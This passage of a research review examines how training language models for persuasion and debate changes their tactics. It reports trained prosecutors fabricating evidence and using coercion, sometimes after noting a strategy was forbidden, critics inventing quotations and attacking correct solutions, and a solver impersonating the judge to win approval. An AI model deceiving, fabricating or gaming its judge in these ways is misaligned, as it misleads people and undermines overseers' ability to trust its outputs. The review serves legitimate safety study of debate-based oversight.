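The researchers then added preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts so that it becomes more likely to produce the better one. They detected no gain (d = 0.03), but with about 175 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.21, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

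The model may also have learned little from the pairs. Each pair consisted of two arguments for the same claim whose scores differed by more than two points, but each score measured how far a single reader moved. The "better" argument may just have had a more persuadable reader. Suppose, as in the earlier example about Anthropic's data, that true effects vary between arguments with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and individual readers vary with a standard deviation of 1. When two scores differ by 3 points, the expected difference in true effect is then only 3 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 1) ≈ 0.25 points.

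Dalmiere and colleagues measured attitudes, not strategies, so their results can't show whether the model also copied the invented statistics in Anthropic's deceptive arguments.

### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it changes the model repeatedly, so a habit that starts out rare can become a little more common at each step. The clearest evidence of its effect on strategy comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, in which Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials.

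The trials took place at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any evidence not on the list as a fabrication. The prosecutor was a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and it had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. After each turn, the juror reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in that probability. The prosecutor argued each case several times, and training made the attempts whose rewards were above the average for that case more likely.

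Some jurors started neutral, at a probability of 50%, and others started stubborn, at 10%. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's probability by 49 points, and the larger prosecutor raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points.

Training also changed how the prosecutors argued. A model labelled the strategies in each argument from a list of 42, 11 of which the researchers classed as misaligned, such as threats, false promises and misrepresenting real evidence. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. With the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutors became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

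Facing the stubborn juror led prosecutors to use false information more often. By the end of training, they did so in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games for those facing the neutral juror. The trained models also made up more information when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had never trained on.

The juror responded to logical arguments as well as lies. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, including some in which they told the prosecutor to use a single strategy, and adjusted for the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction, but logical appeals were positively associated with it too. The reward didn't depend on which strategy the prosecutor used, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find. Invention may have been easier, because a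 prosecutor can always make something up but can only make a good logical argument if the evidence supports it.

Some of these fabrications were probably not deliberate. The researchers showed the prosecutors their own invented claims and asked whether each one was true of the case. The inventions became easier to spot as training went on, but the prosecutors became worse at spotting them. They did worst when asked in the middle of a trial. Training a model to persuade can apparently make it worse at recognizing what the evidence says.

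It is unclear how much of this applies to human jurors. A direct request to update one's belief may work unusually well on a model that has to report a number. The same Qwen model also played the juror and labelled the strategies, so anything it tended to miss would affect both. The setup had no defence lawyer who could point out that a witness didn't exist.

### Customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found smaller changes when they trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts about news stories, and were told to stay truthful.

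For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different personal profiles, who commented on the messages and chose between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

The models trained with the second method beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. These are the shares of messages that contained them, before and after training:

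| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary gives relative increases, which make the changes look dramatic. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test stories. On the same task, Llama's posts became more popular, but fewer of them contained disinformation. The summary also pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods.

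Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more successful, yet misrepresentation increased. The increase amounts to only a few pitches, but if it is real, false claims can become more common without helping a model win, perhaps because they accompany other features the audience likes.

Populist rhetoric, which sets ordinary people against a dangerous enemy, rose by two to three points. It is the category closest to an emotional appeal, but the test didn't isolate emotion, and a campaign statement can be both populist and accurate.

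El and Zou checked one result with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training against simulated customers therefore made Llama's pitches more appealing to real people too, at least when they were choosing between product descriptions.

### Flattery, framing and information

Two other studies used model listeners to see which strategies training would favour. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), persuaders tried to make a listener accept a false claim, for example that a writer had worked in Paris when he had worked in Munich. The researchers had each model write messages using 11 psychological strategies and recorded which messages succeeded. They then used preference optimisation to make the successful messages more likely than the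 failed ones.

Afterwards, the models persuaded without instructions to use a particular strategy, and GPT-4o labeled the strategies they used in 1,919 test cases. For four of the strategies, the table gives the share of cases in which each model used each one, before and after training.

| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the listener | 11.1% → 10.8% | 26.1% → 24.2% | 29.5% → 17.9% |
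| Giving high-quality arguments | 70.7% → 67.5% | 15.9% → 14.1% | 17.4% → 15.2% |
| Framing the claim favourably | 3.2% → 3.9% | 9.3% → 13.2% | 11.9% → 17.9% |
| Making the claim easy to process | 1.7% → 3.1% | 8.4% → 9.3% | 12.6% → 14.5% |

All three models shifted in the same direction, although most changes were small. Flattery had done badly when the researchers prescribed it, so it makes sense that the models used it less. But the new mix of strategies did not make them much more persuasive. Without a prescribed strategy, Llama's success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% and Falcon's from 68.1% to 69.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.4% to 40.8%.

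Flattery may have failed because the listeners were models. In Jones and colleagues' conversations with people, flattery was associated with success, and a person may enjoy a compliment in a way that a model doesn't.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a persuader chooses what information to reveal to a rational listener. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who reveals the whole truth wins 30% of cases. If the prosecutor instead designs an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, it flags 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without saying anything false,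 even though the judge knows how the investigation works.

Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to change a larger one's stance on claims from online debates and Anthropic's dataset. The larger model's stance was scored from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points over three rounds. Some of what the small model learned carried over to two listeners it had not trained against, with the shift rising from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points for one and from 0.80 to 0.87 for the other.

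Cheng and You report, and illustrate with example messages, that training taught the model to include more information and to match its confidence better to the evidence. This agrees with the British study's finding on information density. But the reward depended only on the listener's final stance, so a false statistic could have raised it as much as a true one.

Model listeners may also be biased towards information. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between the arguments models judged would change their minds and those that had changed people's. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic, and less weight to novelty and emotional engagement. Training a persuader against such a listener would reward emotional appeals less, even if they would work on people. So if training against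 models produces few emotional appeals, that is weak evidence about what human judges would reward.

### Putting honesty into the reward

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to stop their prosecutors from lying. Telling them which strategies were acceptable reduced their use of misaligned ones by 6% to 14% before training, but the benefit faded once training rewarded only convictions. The prosecutors sometimes noted in their written reasoning that a strategy was forbidden just before using it. Training them to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it but left their misaligned behaviour nearly unchanged.

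Penalties worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the prosecutor used. A prosecutor that used three of them to raise the juror's probability from 0.10 to 0.90 would receive 0.80 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.10. It would receive more, 0.40, for raising the probability only to 0.50 by fair means.

With this penalty, misaligned strategies fell by more than half. The prosecutors still became about a quarter more persuasive, a much smaller gain than without the penalty. Combining the penalty with guidance and examples of clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini produced the best results. Misaligned strategies then fell by 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 60% for the larger one, while persuasiveness rose by 31% and 48%, respectively.

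The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted evidence. This may be partly because the penalty counted each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor that had already invented one witness could invent five more without increasing the penalty.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined the listener's beliefs instead of the speaker's strategies, comparing what the listener believed after each message with the truth. If a house has no garage but the buyer is 90% sure it has one, the error on that feature is 0.9, whether the seller lied or just hinted. Reinforcement learning with a reward that penalized deception made a model 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models.

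This approach can catch a misleading selection of true facts, which a check for false statements would miss. But it requires someone to know the truth about every belief it scores, and Wei and colleagues' penalty also required a complete list of the evidence. On a moral question, such methods could check the factual claims but not the verdict.

### Training with an opponent

Nobody rebutted the persuaders in any of these experiments. Early work on debate suggested that adding an opponent could make training for persuasion safer. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate multiple-choice questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, using methods such as keeping the most persuasive of several candidate arguments. Judges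 found the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters themselves on the same kind of question. The fully trained model won 67% of debates against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the initial model, and the judge's verdicts became more accurate. The study also trained lone advisers, and the judge agreed with the initial adviser 36% of the time and the fully trained one 50% of the time. The debaters' new tactics worked better than the advisers' on a GPT-4o judge that had no special training, which suggests that the advisers had learned more about the weaknesses of one particular judge.

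These debates were about facts in a story. A debater who defended the wrong answer faced an opponent who had read the same text and could point to the passage that contradicted it.

In 2026, another team used reinforcement learning on debates about competition mathematics, with less reassuring results. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a judge decided whether to accept the solution. The judge was either the same Qwen model or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The critic spoke once in the shorter version, while the longer version let the proposer reply and the critic speak again.

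The team compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. It expected the first, which rewarded the proposer directly for correct solutions, to do best, and the second, consultancy, to do worst. With the weaker judge, the accuracy of solutions after debate training fell between the two. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

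Debate made the proposals more accurate, but the critics learned to attack almost every solution in harsh, emotive terms, whether or not it had flaws. In the longer version, they sometimes agreed with a solution at first and condemned it only in their final turn. The judges increasingly rejected correct solutions. This happened quickly with the weaker judge, and more slowly and to a lesser extent with the stronger one.

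The proposers kept improving even as the judges got worse. Training compared several attempts at the same problem, so the judge only had to accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but it still rewards a proposer more for correct solutions.

The researchers gave two explanations for the critics' behaviour. Critics were rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, even when it was right, and had no separate incentive to be honest. Critics also had the last word. The researchers proposed penalising critics heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is unfounded, and having both sides make their final statements simultaneously.

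This is the most direct evidence so far that training to win debates can teach a model emotive language, but it doesn't establish that the emotion swayed the judges. The critics' attacks also asserted very confidently that the solution had failed, and a weak judge might have believed this even in calmer words. To separate the two effects, the researchers could rewrite the trained critics' attacks in neutral language and check whether the judge still rejects the solutions.

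The researchers ran each set-up only once, with a single random seed, so chance may account for some of the differences in the results. They also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which may have made debate look better. They were more confident about what caused the unfounded criticism, and expected such criticism to recur with other models and other kinds of question under the same rules. They did not know whether their remedies would solve the problem or critics would find subtler ways to exploit the judge.

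## Which moves debaters on moral questions would learn

None of the researchers mentioned so far trained debaters on moral questions, so any prediction about what such debaters would learn is an inference from how often each kind of argument seems to win and how winning changes a debater during training.

### How small advantages grow

When developers train a model with reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which stops it from abandoning ordinary language in pursuit of reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the standard formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift. For a debater whose reward is winning, it becomes:

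new frequency of a move = old frequency × exp(win rate / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the frequencies add up to 100%.

The formula comes from maximizing the debater's score, which is its average win rate minus β times its drift. At the maximum, the debater can't gain by using one move slightly more and another slightly less, so *win rate − β × ln(new frequency / old frequency)* must be the same for every move. Rearranging that gives the formula.

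Suppose a debater has three moves and β = 0.02. All the starting frequencies and win rates here are invented.

| Move | Frequency before training | Win rate | Frequency after training | Win rate if the opponent exposes inventions | Frequency after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned argument | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Emotional appeal | 25% | 48% | 7% | 48% | 12% |
| Invented evidence | 5% | 55% | 43% | 45% | under 1% |

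In the first case, invented evidence wins 5 percentage points more often than reasoned argument, so its frequency relative to reasoned argument grows by a factor of exp(0.05 / 0.02) ≈ 12.2. The emotional appeal wins 2 points less often than reasoned argument, so its factor is exp(−0.02 / 0.02) ≈ 0.37. The weights are then 0.70 for reasoned argument, 0.25 × 0.37 ≈ 0.09 for the emotional appeal and 0.05 × 12.2 ≈ 0.61 for invented evidence. Dividing each by their total, 1.40, gives shares of 50%, 7% and 43%.

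In the second case, the opponent exposes fabrications, and the debater almost stops using them. The debater ends up using the emotional appeal 12% of the time instead of 7%, even though it wins exactly as often as before, because it no longer competes with a more successful move.

The strength of the penalty matters too. With β = 0.1, a 55% win rate would raise invented evidence only from 5% to about 8%.

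### What the formula leaves out

The win rates can't stay fixed. A debater that trains against a copy of itself must win 50% of the time on average, because one side's win is the other's loss. But the trained debater in the first case would win 0.50 × 50% + 0.07 × 48% + 0.43 × 55% ≈ 52% of the time, which is possible only against an opponent that hadn't learned anything. A learning opponent might start to challenge inventions or make up its own.

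Arguments of the same kind also vary around their average win rate, and training favours the best of them. Suppose the win rates of individual emotional appeals follow a bell curve around 48% with a standard deviation of 5 points, while every reasoned argument wins half the time. Emotional appeals would then spread as if each won 0.48 + 0.05² / (2 × 0.02) ≈ 54% of the time. So even if emotional appeals do slightly worse on average, training might find a few that do very well.

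Real arguments also combine several moves, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical training algorithms only approximate this ideal.

A consistent bias in judges can change which moves debaters learn to favour, while random errors only weaken the preference. If a judge decided half of all debates by tossing a coin, a move with a 55% win rate would win 52.5% of the time, but the ranking of moves would stay the same. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, likewise expects random errors to average out and raises concerns about claims that exploit human biases or emotions. It suggests that moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research, the setting it considers, but we can't assume the same for debates on moral questions.

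### Evidence from debates with known answers

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far wording alone can move a human judge who hears both sides. In the study, 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to anchor the judge on early information, include logical fallacies, use jargon or be longer. Neither side was allowed to invent facts.

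The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which of the four manipulations worked, and none was an emotional appeal. With β = 0.02, an 8.6-point advantage would multiply a move's frequency relative to its alternatives by exp(0.086 / 0.02) ≈ 74.

However, the design favoured the manipulator. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so a warning from the opponent might have helped. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may have called a side biased because they had voted against it.

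Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues told models which tactics to use, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let models learn tactics through training. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it for winning the approval of a weaker model, which acted as judge. In one version the solver worked alone, and in another it faced a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

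The solver trained alone learned to cheat by impersonating the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers did this, and its accuracy was falling. The solver trained with a critic didn't learn to do this. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver trained alone, and stayed close to that peak.

The critics behaved less well. They learned to find real gaps in solutions, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. Late in training, they rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when they were instructed to confirm correct ones. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate.

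### Many factual claims

The safest prediction is that debaters would learn to pile up factual claims when a moral question depends partly on facts, as the question about caged eggs does. Information-dense conversation worked best in the British study, and it seems to work on model judges too. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), an AI system won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases. The judge, a Gemini model, often praised the quality and density of the system's evidence, though the reasons a model gives for a verdict may not be the ones that produced it.

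The evidence against this prediction is that newer models gained nothing on average from instructions to use more facts. The elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests made 54% more checkable claims per conversation after coaching, but the resulting gain of 1.0 point could be due to chance. (They had made so few claims before that 54% was only about 1.6 more.)

In a debate, the opponent can also answer each fact with another. If both sides do this, neither gains an advantage, but a debater that stopped might start losing, so training could preserve the habit.

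Short word limits would weaken this move, as they did in the contests with human debaters. It might also work less well on judges who know the subject. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

Confidence is high for questions that depend partly on facts, whether the judge is a person or a model, but low for questions of pure principle, which may have few relevant facts to cite.

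### Invented evidence

Debaters would probably invent evidence if nobody checked it, and mostly stop if opponents or fact-checkers reliably exposed it. Confidence in both predictions is moderate.

Models rewarded for persuasion have learned to fabricate, and GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to stick to accurate claims. But false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so a debater with plenty of good evidence has little reason to lie.

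Having an opponent isn't always enough to prevent deception. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution, but the critic still swayed it easily. Letting the solver reply made the judge focus more on the mathematics, and accuracy then nearly matched that of the stronger judge when the solver couldn't reply.

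An opponent can remove the advantage of lying by exposing only some of the lies. Suppose a debater wins 55% of the time when its lie goes unnoticed and 30% when the opponent exposes it. If the opponent exposes a share q of the lies, the debater's average win rate is (55 − 25q)%, which falls to 50% when q is 20%.

Some invented evidence, such as an imaginary conversation with a farmer, is nearly impossible to disprove. Debaters who used it would still win 55% of the time, so training would shift them towards it. Requiring judges to ignore any evidence without a checkable source would discourage this more than a fact-check that only catches provable falsehoods.

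### Emotive assertion

An emotive assertion uses loaded or emphatic language in place of a reason, as in "This shameful defence of cages has COMPLETELY collapsed." Debaters would probably learn to do this if the judge were a weak model. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, because two teams have seen something similar with different models.

Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to attack nearly every solution in harsh, emotive terms. With a 150-word limit, they became more aggressive and used bold text and emphatic language. With a weakened judge, they also wrote in capitals. When the solver could reply, it did the same and accused the critic of misconduct.

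These model judges may have responded more to the apparent certainty than to the emotion. In an earlier comparison, models gave emotional engagement less weight than people did when judging which arguments would change their minds.

Confidence is low about which moves debaters would learn with human judges. In one experiment, emotional wording made people miss more fallacies but hardly changed how convincing they found the arguments. Human judges may also find accusations and words in all capitals off-putting.

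Speaking last could make this move more effective, but the benefit may depend on the judge. The model judge in Carro and colleagues' moral debates tended to favour the second speaker. The people in Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' study named the real culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first may have helped, but the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the honest side spoke first may just have been easier.

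Emotive assertion is a greater risk in debates about moral principles, which have no solution to check, than in debates about mathematics, where a judge can ignore it and go back to the solution.

### Appeals to the judge's own values

If debaters can choose which side to defend, they would very likely learn to take the side the judge already favours. Models often did this without any training when they had a description of the judge. This prediction warrants high confidence because a debater that guesses the judge's view correctly can win even if none of its arguments persuade the judge.

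A debater assigned a side could still present its case in terms of the values the judge favors. Confidence is moderate that debaters would learn to do this with a single fixed model judge, because models can rank moral rules very consistently. The four debaters in Carro and colleagues' study, for example, consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise when the two conflicted. If the judge is equally consistent, a debater that trains on thousands of its verdicts could learn its ranking without reading a description of it.

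Confidence is low for human judges who change from debate to debate. In the British study, moral reframing persuaded people less than a plain instruction to persuade, and no method of tailoring messages to the listener added more than 1 point. But those models had not practised repeatedly on the same listener, as a debater with a fixed judge would.

A fact-checker can't stop a debater from appealing to the judge's values, because a claim like "you value fairness, and this is unfair" may be accurate. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues suggesting that juries whose members hold different values could reduce this kind of exploitation. But debaters might then learn to appeal to whatever most of the jury believes, and a majority can be wrong about morality.

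### Intuition pumps

An intuition pump is a thought experiment designed to produce a particular gut judgement. A debater arguing against eggs from caged hens might say, "Suppose your neighbour kept a dog for its whole life in a crate too small to turn round in, to save a few pence on breakfast. Would you call that acceptable?" If the judge says no, the debater asks why hens are different.

None of the experiments described so far measured intuition pumps as a separate strategy, and the closest evidence is weak. Storytelling was no more persuasive than the basic prompt in the British study, but a story about someone's experience, unlike an intuition pump, isn't designed to test a principle. The arguments that changed people's minds about the trolley problem mixed several kinds of reasoning.

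There are still good reasons to expect debaters to use thought experiments. They are openly fictional, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct, and they are short enough to fit within a strict word limit. Also, once both sides agree on the facts, intuitions about cases may be the main evidence left.

But the opponent can answer with its own thought experiment, such as one about a poor family that can afford no other source of protein, or point out a relevant difference between dogs and hens. The starting model may also use intuition pumps too rarely for training to make them common. If they appear in 0.1% of its arguments and reasoned argument appears in 70%, their win rate would have to be 0.02 × ln(0.70 / 0.001) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points, higher than that of reasoned argument for them to become equally common.

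We therefore have low confidence that debaters would learn this move, whether the judge is a human or a model. They are most likely to learn it on questions of principle and least likely to learn it when the real disagreement is about facts.

More intuition pumps wouldn't necessarily make debates worse. Philosophers use thought experiments to test whether a principle has consequences they can't accept. The dog example is misleading only if dogs and hens differ in some way that matters morally, such as how much they suffer from confinement. The judge needs the opposing debater to look for such differences.

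### The strongest case that honest argument would win

In a debate, each debater has a reason to expose the other's tricks, so the judge doesn't have to resist every trick unaided. OpenAI's introduction to the method describes how debaters can narrow a large disagreement to simpler factual disputes, until they reach one that the judge can settle directly. A debate about caged eggs could go from whether buying them is wrong to whether cages cause suffering, and then to whether a hen can spread her wings in 550 square centimetres. A debater that has lied along the way eventually has to defend a claim like this last one, which the judge can check by measuring.

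This has theoretical support. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces debate rules that guarantee honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The guarantee covers "sufficiently stable" problems, which roughly means that tiny errors in the smaller claims don't change the answer.

Training can also make honest work the easier way to win. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it gradually began solving the problems correctly instead, because that earned more reward. Honest debaters may also have room to improve with practice. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, most of the human judges' mistakes happened because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, especially in choosing quotations.

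Developers may be able to get the benefits of a critic without training it to win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this on 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions by choosing the best of many solutions and critiques. Choosing solutions by a weak judge's approval alone sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, and selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. If full training works the same way, developers could leave the critic untrained, giving it less chance to learn emotive or deceptive tactics. The group cautions that this kind of selection is only a stand-in for training and that stronger optimisation might give a different result.

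### The strongest case that it would not

All of this experimental evidence comes from questions with known answers. In a moral debate, a debater that is losing on the facts can shift the argument to a question of principle that no measurement can settle, and rely on the judge's values or intuitions. Exposing invented evidence wouldn't prevent this, and in the worked example it made emotional appeals more common.

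A debater may also struggle to learn to win even when it can identify the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues ran a version in which the critic was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them. They also warn that on subjective questions, a model judge may have much more trouble distinguishing sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

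Human judges do not guarantee correct verdicts. In the detective debates, neither side could invent facts, yet people named the real culprit only about half the time. These were hard cases, because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious, but contested moral questions are hard too. Replacing people with a model would add another problem, since automated persuasiveness scores have often been a poor match for how much people's opinions changed.

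Debaters are more likely than not to learn honest argument on factual questions, provided that opponents can reply and judges check what they say. This is less likely on questions of principle, where judges have fewer claims they can check. Training on questions that involve both, such as how people should treat hens, could produce debaters that rarely say anything false but still win by choosing the thought experiment most likely to persuade the judge.
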